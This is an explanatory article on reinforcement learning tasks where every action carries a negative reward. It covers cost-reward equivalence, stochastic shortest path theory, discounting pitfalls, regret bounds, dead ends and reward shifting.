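# Reinforcement learning when every available action carries a negative reward

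## What does it mean for every action to carry a negative reward?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error how to act. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and the learning method adjusts the agent's behaviour to maximise the total reward. Rewards can be negative. A designer who wants a robot to get out of a maze quickly can set the reward to minus one for every step until it escapes. Every action then receives minus one, whether it is good or bad, and the robot maximises its total by escaping in as few steps as possible.

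Tasks in which every action carries a negative reward are common, and they are the normal case for control engineers, who work out how to steer machines and processes. Control engineers write down a cost and minimise it. AI researchers have preferred to maximise reward, as *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) points out, but the two approaches describe the same problem. The paper shows this for any objective that is linear in the step-by-step costs, which includes total, discounted and average cost. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) writes the relation as J(π) = −V(π), where J is the expected total cost of a way of acting, π, and V is its expected total reward. *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) includes a dictionary of the two fields' terms, which defines the "reward of a stage" as the opposite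 of its cost. A penalty is a negative reward written as a positive number, so a reward of −3 is a penalty of 3.

### States, policies and returns

The usual model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has states, actions, a reward for each step, and probabilities for which state comes next. Those probabilities depend only on the present state and the chosen action, so the state must include anything about the past that still matters. The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in the field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), gives the example of a robot that collects empty cans in an office. Its state is its battery charge, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or (when the charge is low) go and recharge. The robot gets a reward of +1 for each can and −3 if its battery goes flat and somebody has to rescue it.

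A policy is a rule that gives, for every state, the probability of each action. The return is the sum of the rewards along the way. Often the later terms count for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. Discounting keeps the sum finite when a task has no end. A penalty of 1 on every step forever then adds up to 1/(1 − γ), or 10 when γ is 0.9, instead of infinity.

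Other tasks end when the agent reaches a terminal state, which is mathematically the same as staying forever in a state where every reward is zero. When every action carries a negative reward, a terminal state, with a value of zero, is worth more than any other state.

The value of a state is the return the agent can expect if it starts there and follows a given policy. The action value, q(s, a), is the return it can expect if it first takes action a in state s and then follows the policy.

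### The least negative number wins

Once an agent has the action values of the best policy, it takes the action with the highest value in each state. If the values are −3, −7 and −11, it takes the action worth −3. This rule only compares actions with one another, so it still works when every value is below zero. The agent must always choose one of the available actions. If waiting or doing nothing is possible, the designer has to include it among them, and it then has an action value like the rest.

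*Finite Markov Decision Processes* works through a hole of golf in which every stroke costs 1, so the value of a position is minus the number of strokes still needed. A player who only ever putts needs six strokes from the tee, a value of −6. Two drives and a putt take three. The best action value at the tee is therefore −3, and the player who picks it has played the hole perfectly while collecting nothing but penalties. (In the sand the putter-only policy has a value of minus infinity, since a putt never gets the ball out and the strokes go on for ever. Some policies really are unboundedly bad here, even though no single stroke costs more than 1.)

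### A small penalty now and a large one later

The agent maximises the whole return, so the least bad action is not always the one with the smallest immediate penalty. Suppose action A gives a reward of −1 now and −10 at the next step, while action B gives −3 now and nothing later. A's return is −11 and B's is −3, so an agent that counts all steps equally takes B, despite its larger immediate penalty.

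With discounting, A is worth −1 − 10γ and B is still worth −3, so B is better when γ is above 0.2. An agent with γ = 0, which the textbook calls "myopic", takes A and receives the −10 one step later. At γ = 0.9, the agent still prefers B if A's second penalty arrives 15 steps after the first, but at 16 steps the discounted penalty is only about 1.85, so it prefers A. Discounting therefore gives an agent that faces only penalties a reason to postpone them. Whether that is sensible depends on whether the designer cares less about later harms or only wanted a finite sum.

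An agent that maximizes discounted return may never finish a task, even when finishing would maximize its total return. *Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two ordinary states and a terminal one. The agent moves from the first state to the second for a reward of −1. There it can finish for another −1, or return to the first state for a reward of γ. Finishing gives a total return of −2, while each circuit of the loop adds −(1 − γ), so the total return from circling falls without limit. But the discounted return is −1 for circling forever and −1 − γ for finishing, so the discounted agent circles forever, however close γ is to 1. This loop contains one positive reward, but an agent can also prefer never to finish when every reward is negative. At γ = 0.9, receiving −1 per step forever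 has a discounted return of −10, so the agent prefers it to leaving immediately for a single reward of −11.

Research tasks have the A-and-B structure too. In *Graph Neural Networks and 3-Dimensional Topology* (2023), an agent tries to simplify the representation of a mathematical object. Every move earns a negative reward, which is larger in size when the new representation is more complicated. Some representations become simpler only after the agent first adds a node, so it must accept a worse reward for one or more steps to get a better total. The discount factor is 0.99, so later penalties keep nearly their full weight.

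### Negative reward, negative advantage and separate cost

People use "negative" for at least two different quantities in this field, and "cost" for a third.

A negative reward is a number below zero for one step. A negative advantage means the agent did worse than some reference value, usually the value of the state it was in. Learning methods that directly adjust a policy rely on this comparison, with the reference value as the baseline, so the distinction matters in practice. The example above shows how much the two can differ. The reference value is −3 if it comes from the best policy, and −7 without discounting if it comes from a policy that tosses a coin between A and B.

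| Action | Reward now | Action value | Advantage over the best policy | Advantage over the coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | −11 | −8 | −4 |
| B | −3 | −3 | 0 | +4 |

B has the larger immediate penalty but the higher advantage in both columns. Its advantage relative to the coin toss is positive even though its reward is negative.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, make the same point with a task that gives a reward of −1 per step. They show two short stretches of behaviour that each total −2, although one consists only of optimal moves and the other only of bad ones. The two differ in regret, which is the negated sum of the advantages measured against the best policy. Optimal moves have a regret of 0. Two steps directly away from a goal have a regret of 4, because the agent wasted those two and needs two more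 to undo them. In another of their examples, one car scrapes a wall and escapes a crash, while a second car is about to hit a wall but has not yet touched it. The second car has the higher reward so far. When Knox and colleagues collected human judgements in a grid world, regret predicted them better than summed reward did, which suggests that people judging behaviour consider more than the penalties they have seen so far.

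Some penalties are counted separately and never enter the reward. MO-Gymnasium's *MO-Mountaincar*, a variant of a standard test problem about a car in a valley, tracks three penalties separately: one for each time step, one for each step in reverse and one for each step of forward acceleration. A designer can add them up, but must then decide how many time steps a step in reverse is worth. Or the designer can keep them separate and set a limit on one, such as no more than 40 steps in reverse. Problems with such limits are called constrained MDPs. Researchers dispute whether a single number is always enough. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal captures everything we mean by goals. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) cites earlier work that challenges a simple reading of this hypothesis with examples of policy rankings that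 no Markov reward can express.

### Why designers charge for every step

The best-known tasks with all-negative rewards are small teaching problems. Two of them are in Gymnasium, a widely used library of test environments. In *Mountain Car*, a car starts at the bottom of a valley and has to reach a flag on the right-hand hill by pushing left, pushing right or coasting. Each step gives a reward of −1, and the library cuts the episode off after 200 steps. In *Cliff Walking*, a player moves on a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns, with the start and the goal in the two bottom corners and a cliff between them. Each step gives a reward of −1, except a step into the cliff, which gives −100 and sends the player back to the start. The best route goes up one row, along the cliff edge and down to the goal, which takes 13 moves for a return of −13.

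The stated purpose of Mountain Car's reward of −1 per step is to make the agent reach the goal quickly. The return is minus the number of steps taken, so the agent maximises it by arriving as early as possible. A reward given only at the goal doesn't necessarily encourage speed. In one of the textbook's exercises, a maze robot gets +1 for escaping and zero otherwise, with no discounting. Every escape has a return of 1, whether it takes ten steps or ten thousand, so the objective doesn't favour shorter escapes.

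The same reasoning applies in research. *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* turns the search for an algorithm into a single-player game in which the player subtracts one simple term per move until nothing is left. Each move carries a reward of -1, because fewer moves mean a faster algorithm. In planning, researchers can either reward the agent for reaching the goal or give it a negative reward at each step until it gets there. *First-Order Representation Languages for Goal-Conditioned RL* (2025) does the second.

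A penalty on every step can also speed up learning. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Sowerby, Zhou and Littman, 2022) compares reward schemes on a chain of 60 states, with the goal at the far end and a discount factor of 0.95, by measuring the action gap, which is the difference in value between the best action and the next best. The gap was about 0.0024 with a reward at the goal and about 0.0485 with a penalty per step, some twenty times as large. A larger gap is easier to detect when value estimates are noisy, and the step penalty did lead to faster learning. This environment is very simple, but *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) reports a compatible result in an extended Mountain Car, where a step penalty means that every transition provides a learning signal and finding the goal is no longer the bottleneck.

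Rewards do not have to be negative. Gymnasium's *Mountain Car Continuous* penalises hard acceleration but gives +100 for reaching the flag. For the task of balancing a pole on a cart, the textbook suggests a reward of either +1 for every step without a fall, or −1 for each fall with discounting. Both favour keeping the pole up for as long as possible.

### Does a negative reward mean that the agent suffers?

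Not by itself. The reward is a number in an objective, and words such as "punishment" come from animal psychology. (Even there the vocabulary misleads: "negative reinforcement" means strengthening a behaviour that removes something unpleasant, which is not the same as a negative reward.)

Tomasik (2014), in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, gives the clearest argument. If an agent lives for a fixed number of steps T and receives only zero or negative rewards, adding a large enough constant c to each reward makes them all positive. Every course of action gains the same total, Tc, so the agent behaves exactly as before. He argues that it would be absurd for the difference between happiness and suffering to depend on that constant. The argument requires a fixed lifetime because the shift can change the behavior of an agent that can end its own episode. Tomasik considers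 whether this change might mark the boundary between good and bad experience, but he finds that implausible, since pain and pleasure would still feel different to someone who knew exactly when they would die. He still gives present reinforcement-learning agents a very small but nonzero moral weight, and he advises caution even about agents whose rewards are all positive.

Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, separate happiness from reward in another way. They define happiness as how much better things turn out than the agent estimated, which is the reward plus the discounted estimate of what follows, minus the earlier estimate. An agent that expects a reward of −3 from B and receives it scores zero. An agent that took A expecting only a reward of −1 scores −10 when the second penalty arrives. They leave aside whether the agent experiences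 any of this. When they fitted the definition to self-reports from a smartphone experiment with 18,420 people, it correlated with reported happiness at 0.56, against 0.59 for plain cumulative reward, and they call the result inconclusive. The definition is a proposal about how to use a word, with weak empirical support, but it shows that an agent whose rewards are all negative need not be doing worse than it expected.

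### When the sign starts to matter

The decision rule works equally well below zero, but the sign of the rewards still matters in some circumstances. The first is when the agent can affect when the episode ends. In cliff walking, a fall sends the agent back to the start, so it can stop accumulating negative rewards only by reaching the goal. If a fall instead ended the episode with a penalty of 5, the best policy would be to step off the cliff on the first move, because the agent would lose 5 rather than the 13 it loses on the shortest safe path to the goal.

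The learner's initial value estimates also matter. Many programs start with an estimate of zero for every action, which is too high when all the true values are negative. Each action the agent tries then looks worse than the ones it hasn't tried, which pushes it to try the others. Starting at zero would not have this effect if the only reward were a positive one for reaching the goal.

An agent that only maximises return can always choose from a finite set of actions, because at least one has the highest value even when all the values are negative. But an agent that must also keep a separately counted cost under a limit may reach a state where every available action breaks the limit, so the rule "take the best permitted action" gives it no action to take.

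## How is the policy with the smallest total penalty found?

Researchers call this the stochastic shortest path problem. An agent moves among a finite set of states and receives a penalty for every action until it reaches a terminal state, which here is its goal. Chance may affect where an action leads. Penalties are not discounted, so the agent minimises the expected total penalty up to the goal. Golf and cliff walking are examples. Xu, Wei and Chen (2026), in *OPSRL-SSP*, point out that the same form covers tasks of fixed length, if the state includes the time, and discounted tasks, if every step has some chance of ending the episode.

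### Bellman's equation and two ways to solve it

Write J(s) for the lowest expected total cost from state s. It normally satisfies Bellman's equation:

J(s) = min over a of [ c(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) J(s′) ]

Here c(s, a) is the penalty for action a in state s, p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that state s′ comes next, and J(s) is the smallest expected total penalty from state s, which is zero at the goal. J(s) equals the penalty for the best next action plus the expected value of J at the state that follows. An agent may return to a state it has already visited, so J(s) can appear on both sides of the equation, and one can't simply work backwards from a known last step.

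Suppose an agent on the top floor of a building wants to get to the street. Taking the stairs carries a penalty of 3. Pressing the lift button carries a penalty of 1, but the lift comes half the time, and otherwise the agent is still on the top floor. If J is the smallest expected total penalty from the top floor, then J = min(3, 1 + J/2). The solution is J = 2, so the agent should keep pressing the button until the lift comes.

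Value iteration solves the equation by starting from a guess, substituting it into the right-hand side, and repeating with the result as the next guess. The guesses approach 2 whether they start from 0 (1, 1.5, 1.75, ...) or from 10 (3, 2.5, 2.25, ...). Near the solution the error halves in each round, because after a press the agent has only a one-half chance of incurring further penalties.

Policy iteration starts from a policy instead. It calculates the policy's expected total penalty from each state, then switches each state to the action that would give the smallest total penalty if the agent followed the old policy afterwards. Taking the stairs has a penalty of 3. Pressing once and then taking the stairs if the lift fails has an expected penalty of 1 + 3/2 = 2.5, so the method switches to pressing. Always pressing has an expected penalty of 2, which is less than the 3 for the stairs,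 so the method stops.

### Policies that never finish

A proper policy reaches the terminal state with probability one from every state. Always pressing the lift button is proper, even though no fixed number of presses is certain to work. For a fixed policy on n non-terminal states, *Stochastic Shortest Path Problems Under Weak Conditions* (Bertsekas and Yu, 2013) uses an equivalent test, which requires a positive probability of finishing within n steps from every state. If that probability is at least 10% from every state, the chance that the agent is still going after n, 2n and 3n steps is at most 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729, and it keeps shrinking towards zero.

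An improper policy has an infinite expected number of steps from at least one state. If every action carries a penalty of at least c_min, where c_min is positive, the expected total penalty is at least c_min times the expected number of steps, so it is also infinite. These penalties therefore rule out endless wandering without a separate constraint. They also limit how many steps an agent can have taken. For example, if the total penalty so far is 50 and each step adds at least 0.1, the agent has taken at most 500 steps.

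Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis proved the classical result in 1991. With finitely many states and actions, it needs two assumptions: at least one proper policy exists, and every improper policy has infinite cost from some state. Bellman's equation then has exactly one solution, value iteration converges to it from any starting guess, and some proper policy is optimal. Policy iteration works too if it starts from a proper policy, and every later policy it produces is then also proper. (The theorem doesn't distinguish good endings from bad ones, so a charge on every step can also cause termination bias, the tendency to end the episode early by whatever means.)

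### What free waiting breaks

Bertsekas and Yu analyse a small example in which the second assumption fails. An agent in a room can leave, which gives a reward of −1 and ends the episode, or stay, which gives a reward of 0 at each step. Staying forever incurs no penalty, so it is optimal and the true minimum total penalty is 0.

Bellman's equation for the room is J = min(J, 1). Every number up to and including 1 solves it, but the right answer is 0. Value iteration finds that answer only if it starts at 0. If it starts at 5, it moves to 1 in one round and stays there, and if it starts at 0.3, it stays at 0.3.

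Policy iteration does no better. The policy "leave" has a total penalty of 1. To check whether waiting would improve on it, the method computes the total penalty for waiting one step and then following the old policy, which is 0 + 1 = 1. This ties with leaving immediately, so the method can stop at "leave". Never leaving would reduce the total penalty to 0, but the method only compares leaving now with leaving one step later.

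When waiting carries no penalty, the smallest total penalty over all policies is 0, but the smallest over proper policies, which are sure to finish, is 1. The standard algorithms tend to find the second value. That is a mistake if the agent only has to lose as little as possible, but it is the right answer if the agent is supposed to finish, as with a robot built to leave a room.

### A small charge for waiting, and what discounting does to it

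If waiting instead carries a penalty of 0.01 per step, waiting forever has an infinite total penalty. The equation becomes J = min(0.01 + J, 1), and its only solution is J = 1. An agent that does not discount future penalties therefore leaves immediately.

The starting guess still affects how fast the calculation is. Starting from a guess of 0, value iteration rises by 0.01 each round and takes 100 rounds to reach 1, whereas it takes only one round from a guess of 5. Bertsekas and Yu generally recommend starting from an upper bound on the total penalty.

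With a discount factor of 0.98, waiting forever gives a total penalty of 0.01/(1 − 0.98) = 0.5, which is less than the penalty of 1 for leaving immediately, so the agent stalls like the discounted agents described earlier. Waiting k steps and then leaving gives a total penalty of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.98ᵏ, which is 1 for k = 0, about 0.68 for k = 50 and about 0.57 for k = 100. Each extra step of waiting lowers the total, so there is no best time to leave. The agent stalls at any discount factor below 0.99 and leaves immediately at any above it.

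A discount factor of 0.98 is equivalent to a 2% chance, after every step, that the episode ends with no further penalty. If someone really did open the door with that probability, waiting would be sensible, because the agent would wait 50 steps on average and receive a total penalty of 0.5. The discounted agent waits as if this were the case, even though no one will open the door.

Tarbouriech, Garcelon and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret Exploration in Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, reject discounting for goal-reaching tasks because it weakens the incentive to reach the goal. They also criticise two other common objectives. Minimising the average penalty per step can favour a policy that stays in a low-penalty loop and never finishes. Ending every episode after a fixed number of steps can lead to the wrong policy if the cut-off comes too early. The room with a waiting penalty of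 0.01 shows all of these effects.

| Objective | Leave at once | Wait forever | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 1 | infinite | leave |
| Discounted cost, factor 0.98 | 1 | 0.5 | wait |
| Discounted cost, factor 0.995 | 1 | 2 | leave |
| Total cost over the first 50 steps | 1 | 0.5 | wait |
| Average cost per step, with a free step back to the room after each exit | 0.5 | 0.01 | wait |

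The penalty per step therefore has to be large enough for the objective in use. With discounting, the penalty for each step of waiting must be more than (1 − γ) times the penalty for leaving, or more than 0.02 times the penalty for leaving when γ = 0.98.

### What still holds when some penalties are zero

Strauch studied problems in which no reward is ever positive, though some may be zero, in a paper of 1966. The field calls this negative dynamic programming, after the sign of the rewards. (Authors who prefer costs call the same thing the nonnegative-cost problem, which can be confusing.)

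Some results hold without any assumption about improper policies. The optimal total penalty satisfies Bellman's equation and is its smallest nonnegative solution. In the room where waiting carries no penalty, the nonnegative solutions range from 0 to 1, and the correct one is 0. With finitely many states and actions, value iteration started from zero increases to the optimal total penalty. A policy is optimal if, in every state, it picks an action that minimises the immediate penalty plus the expected optimal total penalty from the next state.

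The last fact depends on the sign of the rewards. Suppose leaving the room earns +1 and waiting earns 0. Leaving now and waiting one step before leaving both earn 1, the optimal value, so both actions look optimal. But an agent that always waits never collects the reward. This can't happen with penalties, because an agent that puts off a penalty forever never incurs it.

When the set of actions is infinite, value iteration from zero may have to continue past infinitely many rounds, as Maitra and Sudderth (1990) showed in *The Optimal Reward Operator in Negative Dynamic Programming*. In a countdown that appears in one of their examples, the agent picks any whole number n, waits n − 1 steps for free, and then pays 1, so every choice costs 1. But k rounds of value iteration count only the costs of the first k steps, and the agent can always pick a number larger than k, so the estimated cost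 at the start is 0 after every finite number of rounds. In the limit, the estimates for the countdown states reach 1, but the estimate at the start is still 0, and one more round is needed to correct it. In other problems the iteration has to continue further still, and Maitra and Sudderth note that there is no uniform bound on how far, even with countable states and actions.

Bertsekas and Yu returned to finite sets of states and asked which results still hold when costs may have either sign. They show that the optimal cost may fail to satisfy Bellman's equation even if it is finite and at least one proper policy exists. In their example, the agent enters one of two loops at random, and each loop alternates between positive and negative costs. The running totals of the two loops swing in opposite directions. Each loop has a cost of 1, because they define cost as the highest value that the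 running total keeps returning to. But the swings cancel in the average, so the cost before the random choice is 0 rather than the 1 that Bellman's equation requires. This cannot happen when every reward is zero or negative, because the running totals then move in only one direction.

The smallest total penalty over proper policies does satisfy the Bellman equation, and value iteration converges to it from any starting guess that is at least as large in every state. The proof adds a small penalty δ to every step. Every improper policy then has an infinite total penalty from some state, while the total for a proper policy rises only by δ times its expected number of steps. As δ shrinks to zero, the optimal total penalty of the altered problem tends to the smallest total over proper policies in the original.

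Adding δ to every action's penalty also fixes policy iteration. In the room where waiting had no penalty, the policy "leave" now has a total penalty of 1 + δ. Waiting one step first would add another δ, so the two choices are no longer tied, and policy iteration keeps "leave" because its total penalty is smaller.

A different method is needed if the agent should minimize its total penalty whether or not it finishes. When no penalty is negative, Bertsekas and Yu first find all the states from which the agent can avoid all further penalties. They start with every state that has a zero-penalty action, then repeatedly remove any state whose zero-penalty actions all might lead outside the set. This takes at most n rounds. They then treat the remaining states as part of the terminal state. If the smallest total penalties are finite, the classical result applies to the reduced problem, and value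 iteration works on it from any starting guess. In the example, the room becomes terminal and the agent stays where it is.

The results for finitely many states and actions are as follows.

| Assumptions | Bellman's equation | Value iteration | Ordinary policy iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| A proper policy exists; every improper policy has infinite cost from some state | Exactly one solution, the optimal cost | Converges from any guess | Works from a proper policy |
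| No cost is negative | The optimal cost is the smallest nonnegative solution, perhaps one of many | Converges from zero; may stop too high from above | May stop at a worse policy |
| Costs of either sign; a proper policy exists; the optimal cost is finite | The best proper cost is a solution; the optimal cost may not be | Converges to the best proper cost from any guess at or above it | May oscillate; a small added cost per step repairs it |

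With a continuous range of actions there may be no best policy at all. In another of Bertsekas and Yu's examples, the agent chooses an effort u between 0 and 1, pays u, and moves on with probability √u to a state where it earns 1. It pays √u in total on average before it gets there, so a smaller effort is always better. But at zero effort it never moves. (Bertsekas (2015), in *Regular Policies in Abstract Dynamic Programming*, extends the idea of a proper policy to a much wider class of problems, by asking whether value iteration under a given policy leads to that policy's true cost from every guess in a chosen set.)

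### Learning the route while paying for it

So far the agent has known where its actions lead. If it doesn't, it has to find out by trying them, and it pays for every attempt. Researchers measure the price of this ignorance by the regret. After K episodes the regret is

R = (total cost the learner paid) − K × (expected cost of the best proper policy from the start)

*Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path* (Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) defines regret as infinite if any episode never ends. A learner that waited forever without penalty would therefore still have infinite regret. Comparing the learner with the best proper policy makes finishing part of the measure of success, even when the penalties alone give no reason to finish.

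A learner that picks an improper policy by mistake and keeps following it might never finish the episode, which can't happen in tasks of fixed length. UC-SSP, by Tarbouriech and colleagues, was the first algorithm to deal with this problem in general and have an average regret per episode that tends to zero. It plans optimistically, using the most favourable transition probabilities that fit the data so far. If the agent hasn't reached the goal after a calculated number of steps, the algorithm abandons that plan and switches to policies meant to end the episode quickly. Cohen and colleagues use a simpler safeguard in their first algorithm, which makes a new plan whenever the agent reaches a state where it hasn't tried the planned action often enough.

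The guarantees use a handful of symbols. S is the number of states apart from the goal, and A is the number of actions. B is an upper bound on the expected cost of the best proper policy from any state, and T is the corresponding bound on its expected number of steps. D is the expected time to the goal from the worst starting state, for an agent that goes as fast as possible. Costs lie between 0 and 1. Leaving out constants, logarithms and terms that matter less and less as K grows, the regret is at most of the order of:

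- D^(3/2) · S · √(AK/c_min) for UC-SSP
- B · S · √(AK) for the better of the two algorithms by Cohen and colleagues
- B · √(SAK) for the best algorithms since then

The first bound gets worse as the smallest penalty shrinks, because a learner can then wander for a long time before accumulating a noticeable total. With c_min = 0.01 the bound is ten times as large as with c_min = 1. Cohen and colleagues moved c_min into a term that does not grow with K. They also replaced D with B, which is never larger than D when chosen tightly, and is much smaller when the goal is far away but can be reached with a small total penalty.

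They then proved that no learner can do better than the third bound in general, apart from constant and logarithmic factors. The proof uses problems in which every action in every state gives a reward of −1, so the standard task with −1 per step is already as hard as any problem of this kind, up to those factors.

With 100 states, 4 actions and B = 20, the expression B√(SAK) in the third bound is 40,000 after 10,000 episodes, or 4 per episode. After a million episodes it is 400,000, or 0.4 per episode. Halving the average excess takes four times as many episodes. The expression shows the rate of improvement but doesn't predict how much an actual program would lose, because the constants in the theory can be enormous. With the same states and B, and a penalty of 1 per step, the first algorithm by Cohen and colleagues treats an action in a state as known only after 200 million tries, multiplied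 by a logarithmic factor.

When some actions carry no penalty, Cohen and colleagues use Bertsekas and Yu's method of raising every penalty below a small number ε to ε. The learner then solves a slightly different problem, which adds at most about εTK to its regret. They set ε = S²A/K, so the added regret is at most about S²AT regardless of the number of episodes. In the example with 100 states and 4 actions, ε is 0.04 for a million episodes and 0.004 for ten million. Some dependence on the time to the goal seems unavoidable. According to *Dijkstra as an Oracle for Online Stochastic Shortest Path Navigation* (2026), Chen and colleagues proved that no algorithm can remove it when penalties are general.

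When all costs are equal, Tarbouriech and colleagues turn the problem into one without penalties, in which the agent gets +1 at the goal, returns to the start, and maximises its average reward per step. A policy that takes 13 steps on average to reach the goal collects one reward every 14 steps on average, so the fastest policy also has the highest average reward. UCRL2, an older algorithm for average rewards, can then learn this policy with a regret guarantee. This method doesn't work with unequal costs, for the reason given in the last row of the first table.

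Two groups working at the same time reached the B√(SAK) rate in 2021. The main advance since then is in posterior sampling, in which the learner draws a random model of the world that fits its data and plans as if that model were true. The bound for an earlier version was too large by a factor of √S, and its inventors asked whether posterior sampling could match the best possible rate. Xu and colleagues show that it can. Their algorithm draws several models and for each action uses the one with the lowest predicted penalty. It also adds an imaginary state with a penalty of −2B, which is better than any real state, and gives every action a small chance of leading there. This makes little-tried actions look attractive, as optimistic starting values do.

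Their experiments are less decisive than the theorem. On two standard test problems, with 5,000 episodes and 500 runs each, the new algorithm was competitive with the older posterior-sampling method and the best optimistic ones. On 20 newly generated problems, it had lower regret than three algorithms whose bounds have the same leading term. But it was only competitive with the older posterior-sampling method and the 2020 algorithm by Cohen and colleagues, even though both have worse bounds. The new algorithm also requires B to be known in advance.

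*Dijkstra as an Oracle* puts an ordinary shortest-path planner inside the learner. It also tests a known formula for how far such a plan can be from the best one, with the expected time to the goal in place of 1/(1 − γ). At realistic rates of slipping, the formula was uninformative, even though the actual gap was zero for one type of plan.

### States from which the goal cannot be reached

All of these guarantees assume that the agent can reach the goal from every state. A dead end is a state from which it can't. If every step carries a penalty, the total penalty from a dead end is infinite under every policy. If every route from the start has some chance of ending in a dead end, then every route has an expected value of minus infinity, so choosing the least negative value can't distinguish a route with a 1% risk from one with a 50% risk.

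One remedy is to give failure a large but finite penalty. Bertsekas and Yu add an action to every state that ends the episode for a fixed penalty C, so the smallest total penalty from any state is at most C. They prove that, with finitely many actions, a large enough C leaves the best policy unchanged wherever the smallest total penalty was originally finite. They find such a C by raising it in steps until the policy passes an optimality test.

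When every route might lead to a dead end, the best route depends on C, the penalty for reaching one. Suppose a short route has a penalty of 2 and a 10% chance of a dead end, while a long route has a penalty of 10 and a 1% chance. Their expected total penalties are 2 + 0.1C and 10 + 0.01C. If giving up at the start also incurs C, the agent should do so when C is below about 2.2, take the short route when C is between about 2.2 and 89, and take the long route when C is higher.

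The other remedy is to keep only the policies with the highest chance of reaching the goal, and among those pick the one with the lowest expected cost when it succeeds. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld have studied both remedies for planning with dead ends. The second doesn't require choosing C, but the agent will accept any cost for the smallest gain in safety. For example, it would take a third route with a cost of 1,000 and a risk of 0.9% over the long route, which costs 10. With a finite penalty, it would do so only if C were above 990,000.

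A finite penalty for failure seems more natural when we can judge how bad a failure would be, as with the can-collecting robot, which somebody can rescue. If nobody can judge that, it makes more sense to minimize the probability of failure first, though it then helps to ignore differences in risk that are too small to matter.

Dead ends are harder to deal with when the learner doesn't know where they are, because it may discover one only by entering it. If it can't get out or start again, that episode never finishes and its regret is infinite. Tarbouriech and colleagues exclude dead ends from their main theorem by requiring D to be finite, and handle them separately with a variant of UC-SSP.

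## When does making all rewards negative change what the agent prefers?

A trap that ends the episode can be the best place for the agent to go, unlike a dead end, where the penalties continue forever. This was the case in the version of cliff walking where a fall ended the episode. Whether the trap is the best option depends on how the penalties for continuing compare with the zero rewards that follow the end of the episode. Subtracting the same number from every reward changes this comparison in some tasks but not in others.

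### Adding the same number to every reward

A reward shift adds a constant c to every reward. A large enough negative c turns any set of rewards into penalties.

In a task that never ends, with a discount factor of γ, adding c to every reward adds c + γc + γ²c + …, or c/(1 − γ), to the return. If γ is 0.9 and c is −5, every policy loses 50, so the ranking of policies stays the same. The ranking also stays the same if every episode has the same length T, as in Tomasik's argument about suffering, where every policy gained cT. With discounting, the gain is c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ).

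The order can change when the agent's behaviour affects the length of the episode. Without discounting, a trajectory of L steps gains cL, so a shift affects long trajectories more than short ones. If chance plays a part, a policy's expected return changes by c times its expected length. Suppose a quick policy has a return of V₁ and a length of L₁, and a slow one has a return of V₂ and a length of L₂. They tie when

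c = (V₁ − V₂)/(L₂ − L₁)

and the slow policy is better for any larger c.

For example, suppose every step gives a reward of −1. A pit lies 2 steps from the start, and falling into it ends the episode with a further penalty of 5, for a return of −7. The goal lies 10 steps from the start, for a return of −10, so the agent heads for the pit. Adding c = (−7 + 10)/(10 − 2) = 3/8 to each step's reward would make the two returns equal.

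| c | Reward for an ordinary step | Return from the pit | Return from the goal | What the agent prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −2 | −9 | −20 | the pit |
| 0 | −1 | −7 | −10 | the pit |
| 3/8 | −5/8 | −6.25 | −6.25 | either |
| 1/2 | −1/2 | −6 | −5 | the goal |
| 1 | 0 | −5 | 0 | the goal, or wandering forever |
| 3/2 | +1/2 | −4 | +5 | wandering forever |

When c is between 3/8 and 1, the agent prefers the goal, even though every reward is still negative. The agent goes into the pit when the penalties for the extra steps add up to more than the penalty for falling, so negative rewards alone don't send it there. When c is above 1, each extra step adds c − 1 to the return, so the agent gains by never finishing, and the policies that finish with certainty (the proper policies) are no longer the best.

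A more direct fix is to raise the penalty for falling into the pit, though the designer has to know the pit exists. If each ordinary step still gives a reward of −1, the agent prefers the goal once the penalty exceeds 8, and raising the penalty further never makes endless wandering attractive.

Discounting changes the threshold. At γ = 0.9, the return is −6.4 for the pit and about −6.51 for the goal, so a shift of about 0.025 is enough to make the agent prefer the goal.

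Adding a constant c to every reward does not change the preferences of an agent that starts a new episode as soon as one ends and maximises its average reward per step. Its average changes by c whatever it does, because the rewards never stop.

### Changes that keep the policies in order

The shift changed the agent's preference in the pit example because it did not apply to the zero rewards that follow the end of the episode. With discounting, a designer could include them by adding c/(1 − γ) to the last reward instead of c, since that is the discounted value of receiving c on every step from then on. At γ = 0.9 and c = −1, this lowers each earlier reward by 1 and the last reward by 10. The discounted return of every trajectory then falls by 10, regardless of length, so the shift no longer gives the agent a reason to end early.

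This is a special case of potential-based shaping, which Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, reviews the theory. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. The potentials of the states in between cancel when the agent adds up its discounted rewards, so a trajectory of T steps gains γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) in total. In a task that never ends, the first term shrinks to zero if the potentials are bounded. Every policy then gains −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. The agent also can't profit from going round in circles, a failure that Randløv and Alstrøm had observed in 1998. (The constant shift above corresponds to a potential of −c/(1 − γ) in every state except the terminal one, where it is zero.)

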